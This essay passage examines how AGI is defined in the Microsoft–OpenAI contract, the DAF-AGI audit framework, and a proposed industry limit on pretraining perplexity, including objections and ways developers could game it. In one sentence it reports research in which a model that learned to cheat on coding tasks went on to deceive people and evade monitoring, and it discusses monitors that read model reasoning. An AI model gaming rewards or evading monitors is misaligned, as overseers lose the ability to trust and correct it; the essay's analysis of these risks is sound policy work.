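The reported $100 billion profit test of 2023 made the trigger seem easier to measure, but it moved the definition away from its purpose. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that no researcher would call AGI, or build a system that could take over the world's computer networks without ever selling it.

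The agreement of October 2025 gave the expert panel the final say on any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to models and products through 2032, including those that came after AGI, so it would have lost much less from a declaration. It gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anybody had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These are limits on the number of calculations, which the two companies could apply without a panel.

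The panel solved the problem of bias, but its experts would still have had to choose a definition of AGI. Even researchers as well informed as Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel disagree about whether AGI has existed for years or hasn't arrived yet.

In February 2026, the companies announced that the definition and the procedure were unchanged, according to 虎嗅网. Two months later they replaced both with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence.

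The change came just in time to avoid a likely dispute under the old contract, in which lawyers for both sides could have quoted OpenAI's leaders. Within about ten days around Astra's launch, three of those leaders gave different accounts of how close the company was to AGI. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

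A date meets most of the standards that matter for a threshold in a contract, because anyone can check it, neither side can game it, and its meaning won't change. However, it doesn't measure anything about AI. That is fine for dividing revenue, but a safeguard that began in 2030 regardless of what AI could do would be too late if the danger came in 2028.

### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition?

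Part of the trouble with the clause was who controlled it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a way to examine control over definitions of AGI. Its framework, DAF-AGI, scores each definition on five criteria, then audits who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition.

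Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychologists' tests or efficient learning did not, and definitions based on economic value were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The result depended on which definition was chosen first, so whoever chooses it has a good deal of power.

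So far only Aguilera Briones has applied DAF-AGI, choosing the definitions, scoring them and running the demonstration. Aguilera Briones acknowledges in the preprint that other people would need to use it and get similar scores before it could be called validated. The preprint's idea of "definitional sovereignty", a country's ability to contest and revise definitions imported from foreign companies, is also a political aim that readers may not share.

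The audit is useful even without the scores. Under the original clause, OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter, certified the result and stood to gain from it. The 2025 panel took over certification from OpenAI, but the definition stayed the same. In the EU, elected legislators approved the compute threshold and the Commission can revise it, which is a great improvement. But developers still count their own operations, so the Commission needs its new inspection powers to check their counts.

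### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an industry-wide threshold in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that would limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each step up. The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

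To calculate it, a developer gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. With n tokens and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a line of text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 50%. Their product is 0.05, so the loss is −ln 0.05 ÷ 4, or about 0.75, and the perplexity is about 2.1. On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

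Small differences in a model's loss can matter a great deal. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0.

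Pachocki's "common limits" would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because it scores how well a model predicts text, and people wrote much of the text that models learn from. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has used private company code as its test text. If a programmer made a mistake in that code, a model would score better by predicting the mistake than the correct version, much as a machine in Turing's imitation game would do better by giving a wrong sum. Perplexity still rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, although it isn't an imitation-based definition, since nobody has to mistake the model for a person.

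Perplexity also reflects real ability. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to work out that the answer is 408. Such cases are probably why better prediction has gone along with better reasoning and mathematics. As a threshold, perplexity has an advantage over compute because it takes account of better methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same result with a tenth of the compute, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same.

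### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems.

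*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* ("Why can't pretraining loss guard against misalignment risk from reinforcement learning?") (极客慢生活, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |

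A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. If a competitor's index can be trusted, the rule would have raised a false alarm on GPT-4.5 and missed o3. Anthropic's own models show a similar pattern. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. 极客慢生活 connects this risk to Anthropic's research from November 2025, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models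 once the limit rises.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially if companies could no longer improve their models in any other way.

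Pachocki had already conceded the main point in the original essay, which lists four difficulties: comparing laboratories, linking perplexity to practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low the score can go. The phrase "and other measurements" could include a limit on capability after all training, although Pachocki hasn't said what that limit would be.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, defended the idea two days before Kaplan's reply, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone. Even so, they argue that the proposal is incomplete rather than harmful, because an agreed limit would gain time and laboratories could add to it later. This seems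 right if the limit is a first step, but wrong if governments take the agreement as a reason to do nothing else. Larsen and colleagues consider that risk smaller than the benefit.

### Whose text, and who checks?

Losses per token also can't yet be compared between companies, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one model divides the sentence into 16 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. The second figure is well past the point where Pachocki expects new dangers. Davidmanheim warns that in a simple comparison, the difference in tokenization alone would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

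A fairly easy solution to this problem is to use one shared text and divide the loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble such a text without much trouble. Gaming is harder to prevent. They point out that a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as training on data that makes the model slightly worse at predicting the test text and no worse at anything else.

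Someone would therefore have to inspect the training methods and data. The Rupture Brief reports that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier or a government to oversee the limits. Kaplan, however, raised the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside laboratories. By the standards of the DAF-AGI audit, OpenAI's proposal has the same weakness as the original AGI clause, because the companies that profit from crossing the threshold would also decide whether they had crossed it.

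A perplexity limit would not catch Picklock either. A small model specialised in hacking would predict general text rather badly, and its developer might never have signed the agreement. The proposal addresses a different danger, that the largest laboratories will build something they can't control. For that purpose, perplexity has the major advantage that it can be measured early, before later training makes the model useful to anybody.

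But nobody knows which score corresponds to which danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki also admits to not knowing what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. A limit there would be a defensible precaution based on a trend, but it could not measure how far AI had gone beyond people.

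The milestone for lifting the limit also needs a definition. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that companies now use to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Any company could build a new monitor and call it a successor. Unless developers agree in advance on what a successor has to detect, and how often, the rule for starting again will be vague, unlike the rule for stopping.
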